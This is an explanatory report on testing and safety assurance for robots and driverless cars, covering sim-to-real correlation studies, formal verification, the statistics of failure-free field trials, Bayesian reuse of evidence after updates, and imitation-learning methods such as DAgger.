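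The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, where engineers breed controllers like the one in Ronald and Sipper's rubbish-clearing robot. Breeding takes many trials, so researchers wanted to run them in simulation. But a program that selects for high scores will also select controllers that exploit the simulator's mistakes. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used measurements from a small two-wheeled robot called Khepera to build a simulation of it, which they described in *Noise and The Reality Gap*. Controllers that evolved in the simulation to avoid obstacles or seek light behaved similarly on the real robot, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. With too little simulated noise, a controller can come to rely on readings more exact than any real sensor provides.

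### Narrowing the gap

Engineers now use more elaborate versions of the remedies from the 1990s. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists advice from 1993: basing the simulator on data from a physical robot, adding noise to the sensors and motors, and calibrating against real tests.

Developers now extend the method of adding noise by randomising the simulator's settings. The arm might be trained with a different coefficient of friction in every run, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, so that it is likely to handle the real value. But a grip that is safe at 0.3 requires each finger to press with 4.9 newtons, which may crush the cup. Randomising also fails if the simulator lacks the relevant mechanism, because varying the friction on a rigid cup will never make the cup bend.

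Engineers can instead fit the simulator to measured data by pulling the real cup across the fingertip, recording the force at which it slips and entering that force into the simulator. The simulator then matches that cup at the time of measurement, but it may not match other cups, or the same cup later.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the machine's actual computer to a simulator that sends it artificial sensor signals in real time. This exposes faults in timing, wiring and arithmetic, such as the Patriot clock error, that a purely simulated computer would not have. But the signals still come from a model of the world, so the test does not expose problems caused by conditions that the model omits or gets wrong.

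### The same policies in simulation and on real robots

Several research groups have recently measured the gap by running the same policies in both settings. A policy here is the program that converts camera images and instructions into movements.

Most of them report Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*. It equals 1 when the points on a plot of simulated against real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when there is no linear relation. *r* can be high even when the simulated and real rates differ. If a simulator added 20 percentage points to every real success rate, *r* would still be 1.

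Hickok built a simulated copy of a table, a cheap six-motor arm and a set of household objects. The five policies tested had never been trained on data from the real setup. Their tasks were to put objects in a bin, place them next to or between others, or move them in a given direction. Hickok reproduced each of 45 simulated layouts on the real table and ran every policy once on each.

| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real arm | Difference in percentage points |
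|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) | 9 |

The five policies rank in the same order in simulation and in reality, and *r* is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.97. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance, although the last two differ by only one real success. The success rates differ widely between simulation and reality. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. Hickok attributes most of the real failures on the bin tasks to the bin, which was much lighter than its simulated copy and easier to knock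 out of place.

The comparison also didn't test the effect of delay. The top entry uses a language model that takes time to run, and the arm held still while it ran, both in simulation and in reality. The entry's median real run lasted 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. Such pauses are workable when the objects sit still on a table, but not in moving traffic.

In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three existing simulators with real-world tests. They ran five policies on nine tabletop tasks, changing the lighting and image quality, the layout, the wording of instructions or the objects, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. Averaged over these changes, the correlation (*r*) between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

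The averages hide large differences between kinds of disturbance. When the wording changed, VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-robot tests, with an *r* of 0.99. When the lighting and image quality changed, its *r* was 0.24 and its ranking was unrelated to the real one. A simulator validated for one kind of disturbance may therefore be useless for another. Lightly retraining the policies inside REALM raised its average from 0.79 to 0.88. Each task and condition had only five real runs, so some of the disagreement between simulated and real results may be due to chance.

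The most relevant result for safety comes from *MANIGUARD* (2026), which counted unsafe actions as well as successes. It compared three policies in simulation and on a physical arm, in cluttered scenes and at a cabinet, with 30 runs per combination in each setting. The correlation (*r*) between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09, practically no correlation, for the rate of safety violations. Yet the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both settings, such as one policy knocking over an object before opening a drawer.

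Violations may be rare enough that 30 runs give a poor estimate of their rate, so better data could show a stronger relation. For now, the result supports using simulation to discover what a robot may do wrong, but not to estimate how often. Hickok found a similar pattern in a separate comparison of a policy trained on real data with one trained on simulated data. On tasks that required placing familiar objects, misplacement accounted for 69% of the real failures and 62% of the simulated ones. However, when both policies failed in matched runs, the type of failure was the same only 47% of the time.

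Simulated success rates can be higher or lower than real ones, so developers cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. Hickok suggests treating simulated rates as an upper bound, but other studies found cases where real rates were higher. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points lower than real success in all but one comparison. In *X2Real*, Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that a policy placed glasses on a wooden shelf 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation. Their *r* was 0.96 for general tasks and 0.74 once they included three tasks that needed precision. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report that one policy stacked real dishes every time and simulated ones 34% of the time, although *r* across the policies on that task was 0.88.

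Simulation is more dependable for ranking policies than for predicting their success rates, but its rankings can still be wrong. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, while its success rates were wrong by 31 points on average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyRank* that existing simulators predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are numerous and varied. *When the World Is the Test Suite* notes that when the correlation between simulated and real results is low, extra simulated runs do not make an estimate from real runs more precise.

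All these experiments concern robot arms that handle objects, which do not make decisions. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well simulators predict the behaviour of fleets, operators or opponents, where much emergent behaviour arises.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification avoids the counting problem because a proof covers infinitely many cases, which tests could only check one at a time. Engineers describe the machine and its surroundings mathematically, state a property that must always hold, and prove that no behaviour allowed by the description violates it.

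Take a vehicle that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and slows down at a rate of at least *b*, it needs a distance of at most

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*).

If the delay is half a second, the braking rate is 5 metres per second squared, and the sensors detect every obstacle at 20 metres, the vehicle stops in time at every speed up to about 11.8 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, for example, it needs 15 metres to stop. No series of road tests could establish that the vehicle stops in time at every speed in this range.

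On a wet road the braking rate might fall to 2.5 metres per second squared. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second then needs 25 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it assumed a road with better grip. It would also not apply if the obstacle were moving towards the vehicle or if the sensors missed it. Verification therefore moves the uncertainty from the machine's behaviour to the assumptions, which engineers can at least write down and check.

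Learned components are harder to verify. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks in a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network took only five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, whereas a colour image from one of Hickok's small cameras contains more than 900,000. A more basic obstacle is that nobody has an exact definition of "a person" in terms of pixels, while engineers can define "closer than 150 metres" exactly. They can prove that small changes to a given image will not alter the network's answer, but this does not show that the answer was right. Such a proof would also not cover a Marine under a cardboard box unless the permitted changes included boxes.

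### The assumptions behind the tests

A test result supports a claim about a machine in service only if the test resembled service in the ways that matter. In an August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues examined what established methods assume about this resemblance. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the system under test.

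The review concerns software agents that help military commanders. These agents choose their own sources and tools, keep a memory and delegate work to each other. The review argues that these properties weaken all eight assumptions. It excludes conventional machine learning, so extending the list to robots requires a separate judgement. The last column below gives that judgement for machines with learned components.

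| Assumption | What testers rely on | Does it hold for robots and vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Often not: similar images can lead to different actions |
| Specifiable inputs | They can say in advance what the system will receive | In part: they know the sensors but not every scene |
| Fixed connections | The platforms, services and tools it works with stay the same | Usually for one robot, less often for mixed fleets |
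| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Fairly well if they reset the robot each time |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Often not: parts wear, maps age and seasons change |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same from test design to the end of the run | Usually, unless the robot sets its own intermediate goals |
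| Composability | Tests of components are a guide to the whole system | Often not, as the drone boats showed |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Often not when machines are fast or numerous |

Robots differ from software agents most clearly in their connections and objectives. A software agent can call on a new tool or enlist another agent during a task, but a robot arm cannot add a motor. A robot that follows a fixed route also has little opportunity to reinterpret its orders. This advantage shrinks when developers use a language model for planning, as in the top entry in Hickok's comparison.

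The assumption that matters most for emergent behaviour is composability, which means that parts that work when tested separately will also work together. This assumption fails even for robots that do not use a language model. Richard and colleagues add that testing the whole system may not restore confidence, because results can vary so much between runs that they hide the effect a tester is looking for. Testers then need to measure the variation before they can say whether a change made the system better or worse.

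The review finds that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a system's behaviour, but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods for them mature. These claims could concern the system's behaviour on a specific task under specific operating conditions, the whole course of a run instead of its result, whether the system checks important actions against fixed rules before carrying them out, or how much its performance varies between runs.

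A broad claim about a delivery robot would be that it is safe around people. A narrower claim would be that, on dry pavements in daylight and at walking pace, this version of the software keeps the robot half a metre away from standing adults, that a separate monitor stops the motors if the robot comes closer, and that the robot's stopping distance varied by no more than ten centimetres in repeated runs. Testers could check each part of the narrower claim. They would also examine the whole route, because a robot that brushes against two pedestrians before delivering its parcel has completed the task but broken the rule, much like the arm that knocked over an object before opening the drawer.

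Narrow claims are easier to write for some machines than for others. Richard and colleagues point out that makers of driverless cars can specify weather, types of road and speeds fairly well in advance, whereas a military setting is contested and hard to describe this way. Even on a pavement, the claim does not cover children, rain or a person who grabs the robot. Developers can add tests for each of these once they think of it. For situations nobody has thought of, they need evidence from use, and the amount they need depends on how rare the failures are.

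## How much field operation a safety claim needs

Field operation can expose unforeseen faults at roughly the rate later users would encounter them, so developers can calculate how much of it they need to support a safety claim at a chosen confidence level.

### The failure-free formula

Suppose a drone has a probability *r* of a dangerous failure on each sortie. The chance that it flies *n* sorties without one is

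(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*).

If *r* is the highest rate the developer will accept, a drone at that limit is unlikely to fly a long series of clean sorties. The developer chooses *n* so that the chance of this happening is at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the desired confidence. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so *n* is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A claim of fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 sorties therefore requires about 3,000 sorties without one, or about 4,600 at 99% confidence.

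At 95% confidence, a drone exactly at the limit would pass such a trial by luck only one time in twenty, and a worse drone even less often. This doesn't mean that the drone has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

If one failure occurs, the trial has to run to about 4,740 sorties, because the chance of at most one failure, e^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*), falls to 5% when *rn* is about 4.74. With two failures, it has to run to about 6,300. Testers have to choose the rule in advance. If they plan for 3,000 sorties without a failure but extend the trial to 4,740 if one occurs, a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a second way to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

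Good drones can also fail the trial. One that fails once in 2,000 sorties, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of flying 3,000 sorties without a failure. The chance rises to 74% for a drone that fails once in 10,000. A developer who wants to pass therefore needs a drone that fails far less often than the claim allows.

### What the count assumes

The formula assumes that failures are independent, that the trial resembles later service, and that observers notice every failure.

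Suppose 30 drones each fly once a day for 100 days, for a total of 3,000 sorties. They share a fault that brings them all down in weather that occurs on one day in 200. Their failure rate is one sortie in 200, five times the limit, yet there is a 61% chance that this weather never occurs during the trial and no failures are recorded. Because the drones fail together, the trial provides about as much evidence as 100 independent sorties.

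The mix of conditions also matters. If only 60 of the 3,000 sorties take place at night, a clean record supports a night-time failure rate below about 5%, which is little reassurance to a customer who flies mostly at night. Emergent behaviour makes this harder because the number of machines is also a condition. Three thousand flights by single drones provide no evidence about how forty drones behave in the same airspace. Waymo's horn rule, for example, caused little trouble until the cars were parked together.

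If observers notice only half of the dangerous failures, the drone needs about 6,000 apparently clean sorties instead of 3,000. Some failures are hard to recognise even with good recordings. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that does not show whether the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, including how other drivers would have reacted, and they may get it wrong.

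### Miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, applies this kind of calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

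Estimating the death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative uncertainty in a count of rare events shrinks with the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a study needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Over either distance, the cars would be involved in almost 100 deaths.

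Injuries and crashes are more common, so Kalra and Paddock's figures for them are much smaller.

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
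| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Small improvements are the hardest to demonstrate. For cars with a death rate only 5% below that of human drivers, the distance required rises from 11 billion to 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock considered even these distances optimistic because they had treated the human rate as exactly known. Official statistics may miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes, according to one study they cite. The human rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. They concluded that test driving before release could not, by itself, show that the cars were safe. They suggested pilot studies, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

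At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the growth at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years, and reaching 11 billion would take more than 50. A large improvement would show up sooner. If the cars halved the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives roughly 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in about four years at the same pace.

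Waymo's record includes at least one death, so passing 275 million miles does not settle the question. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled, according to the Tucson.com article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. That death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the national rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. The comparison is still harsh on a fleet that counts every death in a crash involving one of its cars, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately, so comparisons with human drivers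 rely mostly on injuries.

The total also combines different places. Waymo's figures up to March 2026 range from 80.6 million miles in Phoenix to 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even with no deaths, Atlanta's mileage alone would support only a claim of fewer than about 56 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 50 times the national rate. This limit is high because the mileage is low, and it isn't evidence that the cars are dangerous there. A stronger claim has to assume that evidence from places like Phoenix also applies to Atlanta.

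### Where testing alone is not enough

Engineers who build flight-control computers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that software have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. To show with 95% confidence that the software met the requirement, using failure-free testing alone, they would need about three times as long.

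The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which is ten times looser. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems, each of which could fail.

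Road deaths are much more frequent, at about one per 3.7 million hours of driving in the US, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. A company with thousands of cars can collect that many hours in a few months, but no airline fleet could collect ten billion hours before the software's first passenger flight.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can expect to reach the failure rate in about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. An emergency system that seldom has to act might come close to this. But slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and for a machine that senses its surroundings, testing this fast would have to be done in simulation, with the problems of the reality gap.

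Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. The faults that cause errors most often tend to be found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in one program's repair record to their target and estimated that finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years.

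These results rule out demonstrating extremely low failure rates by testing, but they do not rule out demonstrating modest ones, such as the drone's one failure in 1,000 sorties. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, worried that engineers who only follow a standard would miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

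### Adding what engineers already believe

Unlike the failure-free formula, a Bayesian calculation includes what engineers know about a machine before the trial. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, then revises those probabilities using the trial results.

The prior is hard to choose. An assessor might be able to defend the statement "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target", but could hardly defend an exact probability for every rate. When there are few or no failures, the unsupported details of the prior can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the statement the assessor can defend. It finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement, so any other consistent prior gives at least as much confidence.

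In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the method to the same human death rate, *p*, of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their assessor is 90% sure that the cars are at least 100 times safer than that. That confidence could be reasonable if, for example, engineers had verified a simple backup system that stops the car when the learned components fail. The assessor also accepts that no car can have a death rate below one per 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

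Infinitely many priors agree with these two statements. For a record without deaths, the least favourable one puts all its probability on just two rates. The 90% goes on ε, the target of one hundredth of the human rate, because this is the worst rate that still meets the target. The remaining 10% goes just above the human rate, where the cars are too dangerous but have the best chance of a clean record. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers is

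0.9e^(−ε*n*) / [0.9e^(−ε*n*) + 0.1e^(−*pn*)].

At 69 million miles, e^(−ε*n*) is about 0.99 and e^(−*pn*) about 0.47, which gives

0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047) ≈ 95%.

The method requires three quarters less driving than the 275 million miles required by the failure-free formula, but this saving depends on the assessor being 90% sure before the first mile. The driving only raises that confidence to 95%. With a prior confidence of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, more than the failure-free formula requires. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the original target, because the assessor has made no statement about rates below it.

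The same calculation works for the drone. If an assessor is 90% sure before testing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 sorties, about 830 sorties without a failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the drone needs about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example for vehicles on farms or industrial sites, in which a strong prior reduces the requirement to less than 1,000 miles.

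A strong prior can therefore replace thousands of sorties, so an assessor needs good grounds for one. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, proved free of safety faults. Such a track record seldom exists for a new kind of machine. Emergent behaviour weakens the prior further, because much of the supporting evidence comes from component tests, proofs and simulation, which can miss interactions. A developer who uses that evidence to shorten a field trial may be cutting the part that would have exposed those interactions.

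The saving also depends on a record with no deaths. After one death, the least favourable prior puts its 90% on the lowest possible rate, one death in 10^15 miles, instead of on the target, because a car that safe would almost never be involved in a death. Under this prior, the death is therefore strong evidence that the cars are dangerous. With one death, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. This is extreme scepticism, but it follows from the assessor's statements, which did not specify how the good rates were distributed. An assessor who can defend a more detailed prior would need fewer miles.

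### When the machine or its setting changes

Every calculation so far applies to one version of a machine in stable conditions. Iterative development changes the machine, often because of a problem found in a trial. The developer has to decide how much evidence the earlier record provides about the new version's safety.

The most cautious policy is to discard field data from earlier versions after each software update. A drone developer who flies 500 sorties a month and updates the software monthly would then never have more than 500 sorties for any version. A month without failures would support a claim of fewer than about six failures per 1,000 sorties, however many years the programme runs. The policy also gives the developer a reason to delay a safety repair when a trial is nearly complete.

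Keeping the whole record is more convenient, but it assumes that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. They thought engineers could be confident that a repair had not done this only after running the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. A developer who adds 100 clean sorties with a new version to 3,000 with its predecessor has direct evidence only that the new version fails on less than about 3% of sorties.

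Zhao and colleagues give partial credit by adding the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

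The last figure is so high, despite the extra driving evidence, because the assessor was 90% sure that the old version met its target but has made no such claim about the new one. There is a 20% chance that the new version is worse, and no limit on how much worse it could be. If the assessor can justify being 90% sure that the new version meets its target, starting again takes only 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding existing knowledge may be unwise, but the example shows that a vague belief in improvement does little to support a safety claim.

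The same calculation applies to a car that moves to another city. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a smaller change, from winter to summer driving in one city with the same car and software. They object to either counting old evidence in full or discarding it. They add a prior claim about the new setting, so that the assessor starts out 80% sure, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one traffic scenario in 10,000. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, which they take as grounds for being 90% sure that the car does no worse in summer.

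They then calculate the lowest confidence the assessor can have that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, it is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90%. They estimate that these 1,000 old winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter scenarios are added, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether the car really does no worse in summer.

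That doubt is hard to quantify. Fewer difficult scenarios do not guarantee fewer failures, since summer may bring more cyclists or children playing in the street, which the car may handle worse than rain. The 90% is a judgement informed by the weather and traffic data.

The value of old evidence also depends on what the developer recorded. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor that can make two kinds of error, intervening when there is no need or failing to intervene when there is danger. A coarse log records that the monitor made an error, but not which kind. This missing detail has no effect on the result until the first error, after which the effect is very large.

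In one example, a monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of error calculates that roughly ten billion further correct decisions will restore the original confidence. If the assessor knows the type, and assumes only a tiny minimum rate for each type, the same method requires about ten trillion, a thousand times as many. This is because a good monitor might almost never make that kind of error, so seeing it once is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never make that kind of error, no number of further correct decisions will restore the original confidence.

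Salako and Muhammad show that the least favourable prior does not provide enough caution when an assessor has only a coarse log, because the method is conservative only about the evidence it includes. They recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of error types and using the lowest. This is safe, but it can leave the assessor with no confidence, which a more detailed log might have avoided.

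If the assessor has some doubt that errors are independent, more error-free operation raises confidence at first but eventually lowers it towards zero. A very long run without errors can mean that the monitor is good, or that conditions have stayed easy and given it little chance to fail. A developer can guard against the second explanation by recording the conditions and making sure that they vary.

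Both 2026 papers leave out changes to the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep it fixed and name updates as future work, while Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues covers a new version, but someone must first estimate how likely it is to be no worse than the old one. This is difficult for a retrained learned component, because engineers usually cannot trace how the retraining changed its behaviour.

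## The cycle of testing, repair and retraining

A developer who finds a fault in a trial has to repair it, check the repair and decide what to test next. The September 2025 Department of Defense guidebook describes a cycle for doing this. It was written for military machines, but developers can use the cycle equally well for a delivery robot.

### One turn of the cycle

Engineers start with a single component, such as a camera and the program that detects objects in its images, and run a very large number of cheap tests on it, mostly in simulation. They start small because a whole machine can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test. The results show roughly where the component works, where it fails and where the outcome is uncertain.

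They then use the map to choose conditions for slower, more accurate tests. A test teaches them little if they already know that the component will fail or will easily succeed. Information theory puts a number on this. If *p* is the probability of failure, a pass-or-fail test yields on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass-or-fail test provides an average of 1 bit of information when failure is as likely as success, but only 0.08 bits when the probability of failure is 1%. By this measure, one test at the limit of what a component can do provides about as much information as twelve in easy conditions.

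Engineers then move to the expensive tests, in which they may run the real machine on a closed track, expose it to simulated threats or give it to typical users in an exercise. If the results match those of the large batch, the engineers add more components or widen the operating conditions and begin again. If the results differ, the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation or its assumptions. The engineers find and repair the flaw, then repeat the earlier batch as a regression test.

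Suppose a delivery robot has to climb kerbs. In 100,000 simulated attempts it climbs the low ones and fails on the high ones, so engineers test the real robot on 30 kerbs of medium height. It slips on five that it had climbed in simulation, all of them covered in wet leaves, which the simulator doesn't include. The engineers measure how well the wheels grip the leaves, add them to the simulator and repeat all 100,000 attempts. They add pedestrians only when the simulated results agree with the real ones.

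The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also wants testers to combine digital models with live data so that they can validate and update the models. But engineers use the simulation to choose the tests that are supposed to check it, so they can miss conditions that it wrongly rates as safe. If every leaf-covered kerb had been low, the simulator would have rated them all as easy and nobody would have tried them. A team can reduce this risk by also testing conditions picked at random from those the simulator rates as safe. If 5% of those conditions are unsafe, 60 such tests have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe condition.

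Analysis on paper can suggest conditions that the simulator lacks. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that applied Leveson's hazard analysis to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those processes had missed, including unclear handovers between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The count does not show how many of the issues would have caused an accident.

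### Testing throughout a machine's life

The guidebook replaces the old sequence of separate test phases with a "continuum" in which testers supply information for decisions from the first prototypes until the machine leaves service. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), likewise describes a continuum that starts when somebody identifies a gap in what the forces can do and continues through the upkeep of the fielded system.

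The guidebook notes that an autonomous system may show emergent behaviour as its surroundings change, that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It therefore recommends continued testing after the customer has accepted the machine. Testers would collect logs and users' reports, repeat realistic scenarios, and use teams that try to make the fielded machine fail. This is close to the argument for field trials, except that the machines are already in service.

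The guidebook acknowledges that continuous testing creates a conflict between speed and quality. Independent testers have to report quickly enough to influence the next decision without making their conclusions less credible. If a thorough set of physical tests takes ten days and the developer releases new software every week, the developer replaces each version before its tests are finished. Testers can shorten the tests and accept weaker conclusions, or the developer can release less often and leave known faults in service for longer. Counting results from an older version as partial evidence for the new one helps only if the developer can show that the new one is no worse.

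The guidebook suggests automated tests and a single team that combines the different kinds of testing. It also acknowledges that contracts and current policy do not always support continuous testing, which becomes harder as systems grow.

### How a field failure becomes training data

When explicit rules cause a failure, an engineer can find the faulty rule and rewrite it. A learned component has no such rule to rewrite, so the engineer changes its behaviour by changing the examples it learns from.

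An engineer starts with a recording of what the machine sensed and did before the failure, and uses it to work out whether the fault lay in perception, reasoning or selection. Someone then supplies the right answer, such as the label "cyclist" or a demonstration of the correct manoeuvre. One example has little influence among a million others, so engineers also search old recordings for similar moments or create variations in simulation. They then retrain the component and test it on the original failure and on scenes it used to handle.

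A recording is especially useful if a person took control, because the robot's last actions before the takeover were probably wrong and the person's actions afterwards show how to recover. Kelly and colleagues used such recordings in HG-DAgger, a 2019 method in which the human driver decides when to take over. Taking over helps because people find it hard to say how a car should be steered when they are not steering it themselves.

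The resulting data contain only the failures that supervisors noticed. If a robot blocks a wheelchair user while its supervisor is looking away, nobody takes over and the robot learns nothing from the incident. If a nervous supervisor takes over too early, the recording does not show whether the robot would have handled the situation.

### Why imitation drifts

Many robots learn by imitation. In the simplest form, called behaviour cloning, a person performs the task and a program learns to predict that person's action from what the robot senses. When the task is driving, a skilled driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the examples show the view from there. If the robot strays slightly to the right, it sees something its examples do not cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the middle.

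Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state a limit on this drift that two of them had established earlier. Suppose a run has *T* steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. If the robot errs on a fraction *ε* of steps in the situations that the expert encounters, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

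*εT*².

At each of *T* steps, the robot has a chance of about *ε* of making its first mistake. That mistake may put it in unfamiliar situations, where it could err on all the remaining steps, up to *T* of them. Multiplying *T*, *ε* and *T* gives the limit, *εT*². This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

For a run of 1,000 steps with an error rate of one in 10,000, *εT* is 0.1, but *εT*² is 100. More demonstrations from the same expert may not help much, because they mostly show the same situations.

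### Corrections where the robot goes wrong

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot runs the policy, and the expert specifies the right action for each situation that the robot reaches.
3. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train a new policy on the whole collection.
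4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the version that performs best in separate tests.

In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert's job in step 2 is to decide whether the robot's action was right and, if not, what it should have done. The robot's mistakes now determine which examples the expert provides.

The theorem behind the method assumes that the robot errs on a fraction *ε* of the situations it reaches itself. It also assumes that one wrong action adds at most *u* to the cost that an expert would incur by taking over from there. The robot's extra cost is then at most

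*uεT*.

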